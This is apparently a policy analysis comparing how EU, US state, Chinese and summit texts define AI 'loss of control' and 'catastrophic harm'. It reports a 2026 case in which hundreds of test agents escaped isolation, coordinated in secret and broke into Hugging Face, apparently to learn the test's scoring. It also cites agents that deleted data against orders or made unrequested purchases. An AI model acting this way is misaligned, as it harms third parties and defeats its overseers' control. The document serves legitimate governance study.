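Stix and colleagues tried to work out what experts mean by loss of control from the scenarios those experts describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and collected every scenario that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Most of the works did not use the phrase "loss of control", so the reviewers kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, taken from the EU Code, the Senate bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. They then narrowed these to the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

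Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure and two an engineered pandemic. The others are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. Stix and colleagues used this set to propose three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Boundary | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage | 0 |
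| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so the boundary could have been much lower. A lower boundary would not have changed any scenario's category, because the least costly of the 12 costs about $30 billion.

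The reviewers plotted the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Both scales run from 0 to 100, and both come from the estimated damage in dollars, D:

score = 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale is logarithmic. A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, scores 100. Each additional ten points means roughly thirty times as much damage, so a loss of about $23 million scores 50. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and the $30 billion scenario scores 71. The authors call these units arbitrary and invite others to improve on them.

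A more serious problem is that the authors could not estimate persistence separately, so they gave each scenario the same value on both axes. Every point therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the graph in effect ranks scenarios by cost. It cannot show a disaster that ends quickly or a minor nuisance that nobody can ever stop, which are the cases where the harm done does not match the degree of control lost.

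Stix and colleagues infer from the empty lower corner that experts do not use "loss of control" for small events, including anything that had happened by 2025. This inference is weak because people who write scenarios about advanced AI are usually trying to show why it might be dangerous, so they have little reason to imagine a $5 million accident. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may also be over-represented, because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain, so the review barely covers passive loss of control.

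Their legal argument is better. Read literally, the EU definition would cover a coding agent that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, since its user could not "reliably direct" it. It would also cover an OpenAI agent that bought an item when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. But the Code classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, which EU law limits to risks with a significant impact on the Union market that can spread at scale, and one unwanted purchase hardly meets that test.

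### 失控, 可控 and 安全

The usual Chinese term for "loss of control" is 失控 (*shīkòng*), from the characters for "lose" and "control". It is an everyday word that also describes a car with failed brakes, a spreading fire or a person's temper. Like the English phrase, it does not specify who had control or whether they can get it back.

Chinese experts published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. One of its principles is 可信应用、防范失控, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control", which it connects with threats to human survival and development. This is close to the narrowest Western readings. But the framework also uses 失控 for knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because AI might put that knowledge within reach of terrorists. In that case the AI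 does what its user wants, and the authorities lose control over dangerous knowledge. The Safety Report would classify this as malicious use. "Loss of control" would be an accurate translation in both places, but an American reader could misunderstand the second.

可控 (*kěkòng*) means "controllable". The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a Chinese government expert committee issued in 2021, explain it to mean that people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with an AI system and stop the system's operation at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. Explained this way, the word means much the same as it would in the EU Code.

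The word "controllable" (可控) has another history in Chinese technology policy. The National Security Law of 2015 calls for core information technology and critical infrastructure to be 安全可控, "secure and controllable", and foreign companies feared that officials would use the phrase to exclude their products. A related expression, 自主可控, adds a word for "self-reliant" and does refer to independence from foreign suppliers. According to the official account of a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for a base of AI hardware and software that was 自主可控, and separately for AI that was 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable". Officials usually add 自主 when they mean independence from foreign technology, so "controllable" on its own, in a passage about the risks of AI, most naturally means that people can direct and stop the system.

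It is harder to settle whether those people include the state. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 calls for human control and for technology that is auditable, supervisable and traceable, but does not specify who should do the auditing. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state. A chatbot that produced such content at its user's request would be under the user's control but not the regulator's. The word 可控 allows this political reading but does not require it.

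The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack). Britain has an AI Security Institute and South Korea an AI Safety Institute, but their names are usually the same in Chinese. An American delegation could therefore agree to a dialogue on "AI safety" with accidents in mind, while the Chinese text also covered hacking and threats to public order. Drafters could prevent this by using more specific Chinese terms, such as 功能安全 (functional safety) and 信息安全 (information security).

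### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

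METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

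Applying the definitions to these facts gives the following results.

| Definition | Loss of control? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Regaining control was possible and apparently not "extremely costly" |
| *2026 Singapore Consensus* | Probably not | OpenAI had a path to regaining control once it identified the agents |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | Probably not | The attack itself did not pose "catastrophic and existential risks" |
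| RAND report, 2025 | Probably yes | Oversight failed, with unintended and arguably "potentially catastrophic" consequences |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Yes if read literally, otherwise disputed | OpenAI could not "reliably direct" the agents, but the risk must also be systemic |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents operated beyond the scope their operators intended |

The answer under the Safety Report depends partly on what control means. OpenAI owned the test and could presumably have stopped it at any time, so on one view the agents never left its control. But for nine days after the attack began, OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop. If control requires that knowledge as well as the ability to stop the agents, they were outside anyone's control for that period. The report's second condition would still exclude the incident, because the attackers were hard to find,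 not hard to shut down. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause was expensive, but the expense seems to have gone toward preventing a repetition rather than regaining control.

Under the Singapore text, a reader could conclude that control failed in July without any loss of control. Its glossary defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired, and nobody intervened before the break-in. But its definition of loss of control also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The Shanghai statement has no test of recovery, and the argument there is about the word "posing". Someone could reasonably claim that hundreds of agents coordinating in secret pose a catastrophic risk even if this attack did limited damage, but whether the condition is met would then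 depend on a forecast.

Under the Senate bill, the only doubt about whether the agents meet the definition comes from its final clause, which covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A defence lawyer might argue that "otherwise" extends the requirement of harm to humanity to every item on the list. The more natural reading applies the requirement only to the last item, and on that reading the agents meet the definition in several ways.

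Under the EU Code, the dispute is whether a break-in at one company, even one that much of the AI industry relies on, affects the Union market significantly enough. A signatory would not have to settle this before reporting the incident. It must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July, the deadline was 25 July, whether or not anyone called the event a loss of control.

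On Apollo's scale, the incident would be a Deviation unless the damage exceeded about $1.4 billion. That seems a mild name for an attack by 700 agents, and we can learn little about the agents' behaviour from the cost of the damage. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse events. An ordinary Chinese speaker could certainly describe the agents as 失控, but the incident falls far short of the threat to human survival described in Framework 2.0.

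A small change in the facts would have changed several of these answers. If some of the agents had copied themselves to computers outside OpenAI's reach and kept running after 20 July, the Singapore definition would probably have applied. Whether the Safety Report's definition applied would have depended on how much it cost to find all the copies.

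## What "catastrophic harm" can mean

The Bletchley Declaration warns of catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", so it covers both a terrorist's use of a model and a model's own failure. It doesn't specify how much harm amounts to a catastrophe, which kinds of harm count, or how close the causal link to AI must be. If a chatbot helped a trained biologist finish a pathogen that killed 200 people, one government might think 200 deaths too few to count as catastrophic, while another might accept the number but blame the biologist rather than the chatbot.

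Other texts use other adjectives. The Seoul ministers wrote of "severe risks", and AI companies promised at the same summit to define when such risks would become "intolerable". "Severe" describes the size of a harm, while "intolerable" also depends on who bears it and what they get in return. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, defines catastrophic risks as "severe, irreversible or globally disruptive harms to human societies". The "or" makes this definition very broad, so the death of a small community's language would count because it is irreversible.

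California and New York have turned "catastrophic" into numbers, because companies there have to know which risks to assess and which incidents to report.

### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on a certain scale. The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

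- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

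The statute requires more than 50 victims, and a model that escapes its developer poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could contribute to harm on the required scale. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* misstates both points. It gives the first figure as "50 or more" and lists the three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the numerical thresholds.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Property damage counts separately, so an incident with 50 deaths and $900 million in damage would fall short on both measures. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share prices doesn't count. The law leaves "incident" undefined. If a model helped someone poison five people in each of 20 cities, a lawyer could argue that this was one incident with 100 victims or 20 incidents with five each.

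A second term, "critical safety incident", determines what developers must report to the state. It covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, or unauthorised access or changes to, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

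The loss-of-control item has no minimum number of victims, so one injured person is enough. But the statute doesn't define "loss of control", so the disagreements about that phrase apply here too. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face break-in, and without one it would not qualify under this item on any definition.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Under its whistleblower protections, the theft of a model's weights counts even if it only damages property, but under its reporting requirements for developers, the theft counts only if somebody is hurt.

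### How New York arrived at the same numbers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the threshold for this harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would largely rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

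The rewritten version repealed New York's first text, which set the threshold at 100 deaths. The current definitions, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. They match California's reporting provisions almost word for word, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

California's threshold had also been higher. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 people. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 ways the bill's supporters narrowed it to satisfy opponents. The list omits the cut from 100 to 50, which broadened the definition.

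Both states also dropped some reporting of near misses. In the repealed New York text on the New York State Senate website, certain events counted as safety incidents if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The California committee says the final SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. In both laws, the deception item can still apply when nobody has been hurt.

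The two states still have different reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

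A fixed sum of money would be harder to use as a threshold in diplomacy. Damage of $200 million is far below the American threshold, but it is more than Tuvalu's economy produces in a year. An international threshold might need to measure damage against national income, which would make the same cyberattack catastrophic in one country and not in another.

### The European Union's harm terms

The EU AI Act defines its most serious category, "systemic risk", without a threshold of deaths or euros. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A "systemic risk" is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security,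 fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The EU law's numerical threshold is based on computing power. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Officials can therefore identify which companies have duties without first agreeing on what a catastrophe is, but the threshold doesn't help them decide whether a particular event was serious enough to be systemic.

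"Serious incident" is a separate and much lower test. The definition quoted in DLA Piper (2025) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so the test is closer to California's "critical safety incident" than to its "catastrophic risk".

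Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* distinguishes two duties that use this term. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, must report to national authorities, while providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report to the EU's AI Office. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 covers only the duty for high-risk systems.

For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline is probably shorter for infrastructure than for a death because a failing power grid can get worse while officials wait.

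### How close the link to AI must be

Suppose the biologist asked the model how to fix one failed step in growing the pathogen. The test under SB 53 would be whether the model gave expert-level assistance and the developer's work materially contributed to the deaths. The statute doesn't define "materially", but it excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad kind of AI model behind most chatbots. The developer could rely on this exclusion if the same advice were in a textbook, but not merely because a competitor's chatbot gave the same answer.

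The repealed New York text required a closer link. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer could have argued that very few biologists are murderers, so mass murder was not a probable consequence of releasing a useful model.

The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" is looser, and the biologist's own decision to kill would not necessarily break the causal link between the advice and the harm. But a model that gave correct advice did not malfunction, so the case would depend on whether giving the advice was an "incident".

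The Bletchley Declaration requires only that the harm come from a model's "most significant capabilities". Governments have a practical interest in how direct a causal link others think this requires. If a country's companies publish their models for anyone to download, a loose standard could make that country responsible for crimes that foreigners commit abroad using those models. Its diplomats would have good reason to accept a low death threshold for "catastrophic harm" but insist on a close causal link.

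### What each side puts on its list

Chinese official documents include several of the same risks as the American and European texts. Framework 2.0 covers knowledge of weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the framework's first version, from 2024, also covers cyberattacks and failures in energy, finance, transport and telecommunications.

The same documents give political order more prominence than the American laws do. The first framework includes "cognitive warfare", meaning the use of AI to spread false material and interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or jeopardise another state's sovereignty. In February 2024, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI that list 31 risks in five groups.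 The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security, and the undermining of national unity and social stability.

None of these documents sets a number of deaths or a financial loss above which an AI harm becomes catastrophic. The TC260 list also covers everyday matters such as discrimination and breaches of commercial ethics, so a risk is not catastrophic just because it appears there. But the 2023 rules require providers to undergo a security assessment if their generative AI services can influence public opinion or mobilise society, which indicates that the government takes that influence seriously.

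| Harm | California and New York ("catastrophic risk") | European Union ("systemic risk" and related texts) | China (frameworks and content rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Yes, above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Yes, above the threshold and without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| AI that escapes human control | Yes, above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
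| Large-scale political manipulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breaches of fundamental rights | No | Yes | Discrimination and privacy, among lesser risks |
| Content that challenges the ruling system | No | No | Yes |

The European list is in some ways closer to China's than to California's. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act includes harm to democratic processes, harm to public and economic security, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. But the EU wants to protect citizens' ability to choose their government, while the Chinese content rules protect one system of government against challenge.

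California's legislators knew about manipulation but left it out of SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk". The committee analysis of the bill describes AI fakes in election campaigns and chatbots that persuade better than people do, and warns that such exploitation at scale "could undermine democratic institutions". It also discusses job losses and dependence on a few companies' models. None of these harms counts towards "catastrophic risk" unless it involves one of the three kinds of conduct.

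Governments that object to "disinformation" disagree considerably about what the word covers. The Bletchley Declaration mentions it as a danger that frontier AI may amplify, and the United States and China both object to foreign governments spreading lies among their citizens. But suppose citizens openly use AI agents to organise a national strike, and every message is true. This would be ordinary politics in the United States and Europe, but the Chinese rules could prohibit the messages for undermining social stability, which TC260 lists separately from false information. China might therefore use a treaty duty to prevent "catastrophic disinformation" to ask for help against a protest movement.

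The positions can also be reversed. If police used AI to identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration, European officials might see a serious breach of fundamental rights, while Chinese officials might see a legitimate way to maintain public order.

Military harm is missing from the American and European laws for a different reason, which is that legislators usually leave defence to other laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government", and the EU Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military or national security purposes. Yet the experts whom Ebner and colleagues surveyed ranked military use as the most severe of the catastrophic risks. If two rival powers left military harm out of a treaty, they would leave out much of what each fears from the other.

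### Three invented events

In the first event, an AI agent escapes its developer's control and causes a leak at a chemical plant, which kills 60 people and does $200 million in damage. In the second, an agent acting without human oversight attacks a payments network. Nobody dies, but the outage costs businesses $1.5 billion over two days, mostly in lost sales. In the third, a foreign group uses AI agents to spread forged recordings of ministers through thousands of fake accounts. Again nobody dies, but the governing coalition starts to break up.

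The table assumes that all three events involve frontier models and were foreseeable.

| Test | 60 deaths, $200 million in damage | No deaths, $1.5 billion outage | No deaths, destabilized government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: "catastrophic harm" | Open | Open | Open |
| California and New York: "catastrophic risk" | Yes | Only if enough of the lost sales count as loss of property | No |
| New York's repealed text: "critical harm" | No | Probably | No |
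| EU: "serious incident" | Yes | Probably, as serious harm to property | Only if it breached rules protecting fundamental rights |
| EU: "systemic risk" | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Chinese documents | Grave, but no threshold | Grave, but no threshold | Grave, as a threat to sovereignty and social order |

The chemical leak's 60 deaths fall between New York's old threshold and its new one, so the change in threshold determines whether the leak qualifies.

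The outage is the hardest case under American law. A shop that could not take payments for two days has lost income, but it may not have lost property. The earlier version of SB 53 referred to "damage to rights in money or property", which might have covered lost income more easily. If a court decided that lost sales don't count as lost property, a developer might not have to report a $1.5 billion attack, although it would have to report a loss of control that broke one person's arm. If the agent had instead made a mistake during routine maintenance, as Amazon's coding agent did, the outage would fall outside California's definition whatever it cost.

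Under the EU definition, the outage would probably not count as a disruption of critical infrastructure, because the definition requires the disruption to be irreversible and the payments network was working again after two days. Regulators would have to rely on harm to property instead, and would face much the same question about lost sales.

Washington and Beijing could easily agree that the chemical leak was a catastrophe. They would have more trouble agreeing about the forged recordings. American officials might consider the recordings a grave foreign attack, even though California's law leaves them out. But if American officials called them an "AI catastrophe", they would set a precedent that China could apply to truthful criticism of its own government.

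### Why a legislature can settle on a number

A legislature doesn't need the consent of everyone it regulates. SB 53 became law even though the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, opposed it. In diplomacy, a government that dislikes the threshold can refuse to sign, and it may be the government whose laboratories matter most.

Domestic politics can involve a veto too. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill, then convened an expert group whose recommendations legislators used as the basis for SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed a complete rewrite and treated it as her best offer, which legislators could not accept. Legislative leaders eventually won a stronger version, though it was largely based on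 California's language. The numbers are the same as California's, but New York's reporting deadline is much shorter. Both sides could use California's law as a compromise and trade one clause for another.

The stakes were also fairly low. California's law mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Crossing its threshold doesn't oblige a company to stop training a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. It is easier to agree on a threshold of 50 people for filing reports than for determining which country must shut down a project.

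If the number proves wrong, a later legislature can change it by majority vote. New York did so before its law took effect. Courts can settle what "materially contribute" means without legislators having to negotiate again. Two rival countries would normally need each other's agreement to do either.

China already uses numbers to classify workplace accidents, so a reluctance to use them does not explain why it has not stated a threshold for AI. Its 2007 workplace safety regulations classify an accident as "especially serious" if it causes at least 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in direct losses. The central government could impose those figures on every province and factory, but it cannot set a threshold for the United States, and California's threshold of 50 people does not bind China.

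Rival governments could copy one part of California's method by setting a numerical threshold only for harms on all their lists, such as deaths from biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. China would then have to accept a definition that left out threats to its political system, and Europe would have to accept one that left out violations of fundamental rights. Each might still prefer to leave "catastrophic" undefined so that it can say the word covers the harms it cares about most.

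## What the AI summit declarations led to

Governments have held four summits in the series that began at Bletchley Park. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers planned to work out when the risks of an AI model become severe and hoped to have proposals ready for the third, in Paris. The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such proposals. The declaration from the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, does not contain the word "risk".

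### Bletchley, 2023

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments attributed the dangers of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last few words suggest that "issues of control" means only unintended behaviour. But three sentences later the governments warn that catastrophic harm may be unintentional, which better fits the stronger reading that people could no longer stop the system. A government can cite the declaration to support either reading.

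The signatories also avoided estimating the likelihood of catastrophe. They wrote that risks "may arise" and that there is "potential for" catastrophe. A government that put the chance at one in ten and one that put it at one in a million could both endorse those words, though the first would presumably want much stricter rules.

Even the scope of the declaration is ambiguous. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That means only a handful of models if "today" is the day someone reads the text, but many ordinary ones if it is November 2023, because developers have since surpassed the leading systems of that month.

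The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", so each country would write its own. They did not promise thresholds. A smaller group went further on 2 November. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed closer work on testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China endorsed the general warning but is not named in the text on testing. This does not prove that it refused, since the host may not have asked it.

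### Seoul, 2024

Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were much more specific. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One was the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a capability or propensity to evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or replicating without explicit human permission.

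This is a clear advance on "issues of control", because officials could test whether a model copies itself without permission. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 communicated even though OpenAI meant to isolate them, so they would at least have raised the question of evasion. But the ministers did not decide how much evasion or assistance would count as severe. Suppose a model raised a chemistry student's chance of making a nerve agent from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. One government might say that the model had tripled the danger, and another that the student would still almost certainly fail.

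Thresholds were supposed to settle such cases. The ministers planned to identify the point at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations" and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This wording did not require any government or institution to write the proposals, and ministers could have considered and rejected them all without breaking the promise.

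The hosts described the agreement in firmer terms. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* presented it as the first agreement between countries "to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said governments would "set" them. The ministers had written "identify" and had not called the thresholds shared. Identifying a threshold sounds like discovering a fact about the technology, but setting one means choosing how much danger to accept, and governments are more likely to disagree about that.

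China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. Its representatives attended, and the UK government reported that they took part in discussions on AI safety. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement. China's reasons are unknown, and its absence from the Seoul list does not show that it objected to the move from warnings to thresholds. Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed the Bletchley text and are missing from the list, and few people would infer that Ireland objected to thresholds, particularly as the European Union signed.

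Companies made a stricter promise than governments did. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among them. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish, before the summit in France, the thresholds at which it considered a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

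For example, a company might decide that none of its models should give a beginner a working method for making a nerve agent. If tests showed that a new model did so, the company would add filters and test again. If the filters failed, the company would have to withhold the model to keep its promise. Another company could choose a far more permissive threshold and still keep the same promise.

Companies from rival countries could sign one text because each would supply its own definition of "intolerable". More companies had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Governments could have taken the same approach and published national thresholds side by side, which would at least have made any differences visible.

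### Paris, 2025

The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) mentions neither thresholds nor severe risks. It praises the earlier summits and adds, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The signatories promised to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Most of the text is about other topics, such as access to AI in poorer countries, energy use and jobs. Its main new project was a platform for AI in the public interest.

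Most of the governments that had planned at Seoul to work on thresholds still signed the Paris statement, which records no progress on their proposals and sets no new date for them. Of the 27 countries, 21 appear on the Canadian government's published list of signatories.

ThePrint counted 58 countries as signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later gave a total of 64. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

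A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British objected partly to the text's vagueness, but Vance's speech suggests that the Americans had a different worry. They would probably have liked a precise text with strict thresholds even less.

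### New Delhi, 2026

The United States and the United Kingdom both returned as endorsers at the next summit. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations, and Telangana Today (2026) later counted 91. China and Russia also endorsed the declaration, so it brought together the leading AI powers on a larger scale than Bletchley did.

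The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains almost nothing on the dangers that prompted the first summit. Its section "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "harm" or "control".

One sentence in the New Delhi declaration closely resembles one from Bletchley. At Bletchley, governments said that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". At New Delhi, they said that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence is much weaker, whether or not the drafters worked from the Bletchley text.

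Governments had settled on the declaration's wording before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft dated 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the final version, and the two differ only in small matters such as spelling and grammar. The draft is marked "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, which might show whether a government proposed stronger language and had to give it up, or whether none proposed it.

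| Text | Most serious danger mentioned | Wording on control | Wording on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" | None |
| Seoul ministers | "severe risks" | Models that "evade human oversight" | Proposals planned before Paris |
| Paris | Risks to "information integrity" | None | None |
| New Delhi | None | None | None |

The number of signatories roughly doubled at Paris and rose again at New Delhi, while the wording on the gravest dangers disappeared. In 2023, constructive ambiguity allowed rival governments to mention a catastrophe without agreeing on what it was. The 2026 text has no such wording, so governments did not need ambiguity on this subject to sign it.

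### The call for red lines

In September 2025, between the Paris and New Delhi summits, a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners asked governments to be more specific. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged them to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that were "operational" and had "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line here is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 90 organisations supported the call. Several of the organisations were Chinese, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

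The campaign gives examples of red lines, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but it does not endorse any particular one and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Like the Bletchley hosts, the organisers gathered signatures by asking people to agree that limits should exist before asking where they should be. This is reasonable for a petition, because its signatories do not have to carry it out. But it makes the number of signatures weak evidence that governments could agree on any one prohibition.

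By late November 2026, governments had announced no such agreement, though they and the companies had issued further appeals. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI, which 22 leaders endorsed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders pointed out that AI systems had recently evaded safeguards in tests and broken into real systems. In the text, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), they ask UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they do not specify the thresholds. The United States, China and the United Kingdom have not signed the call.

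The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (reported in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). An agreement without the United States could still bind other countries, but it would leave out many of the most advanced AI developers.

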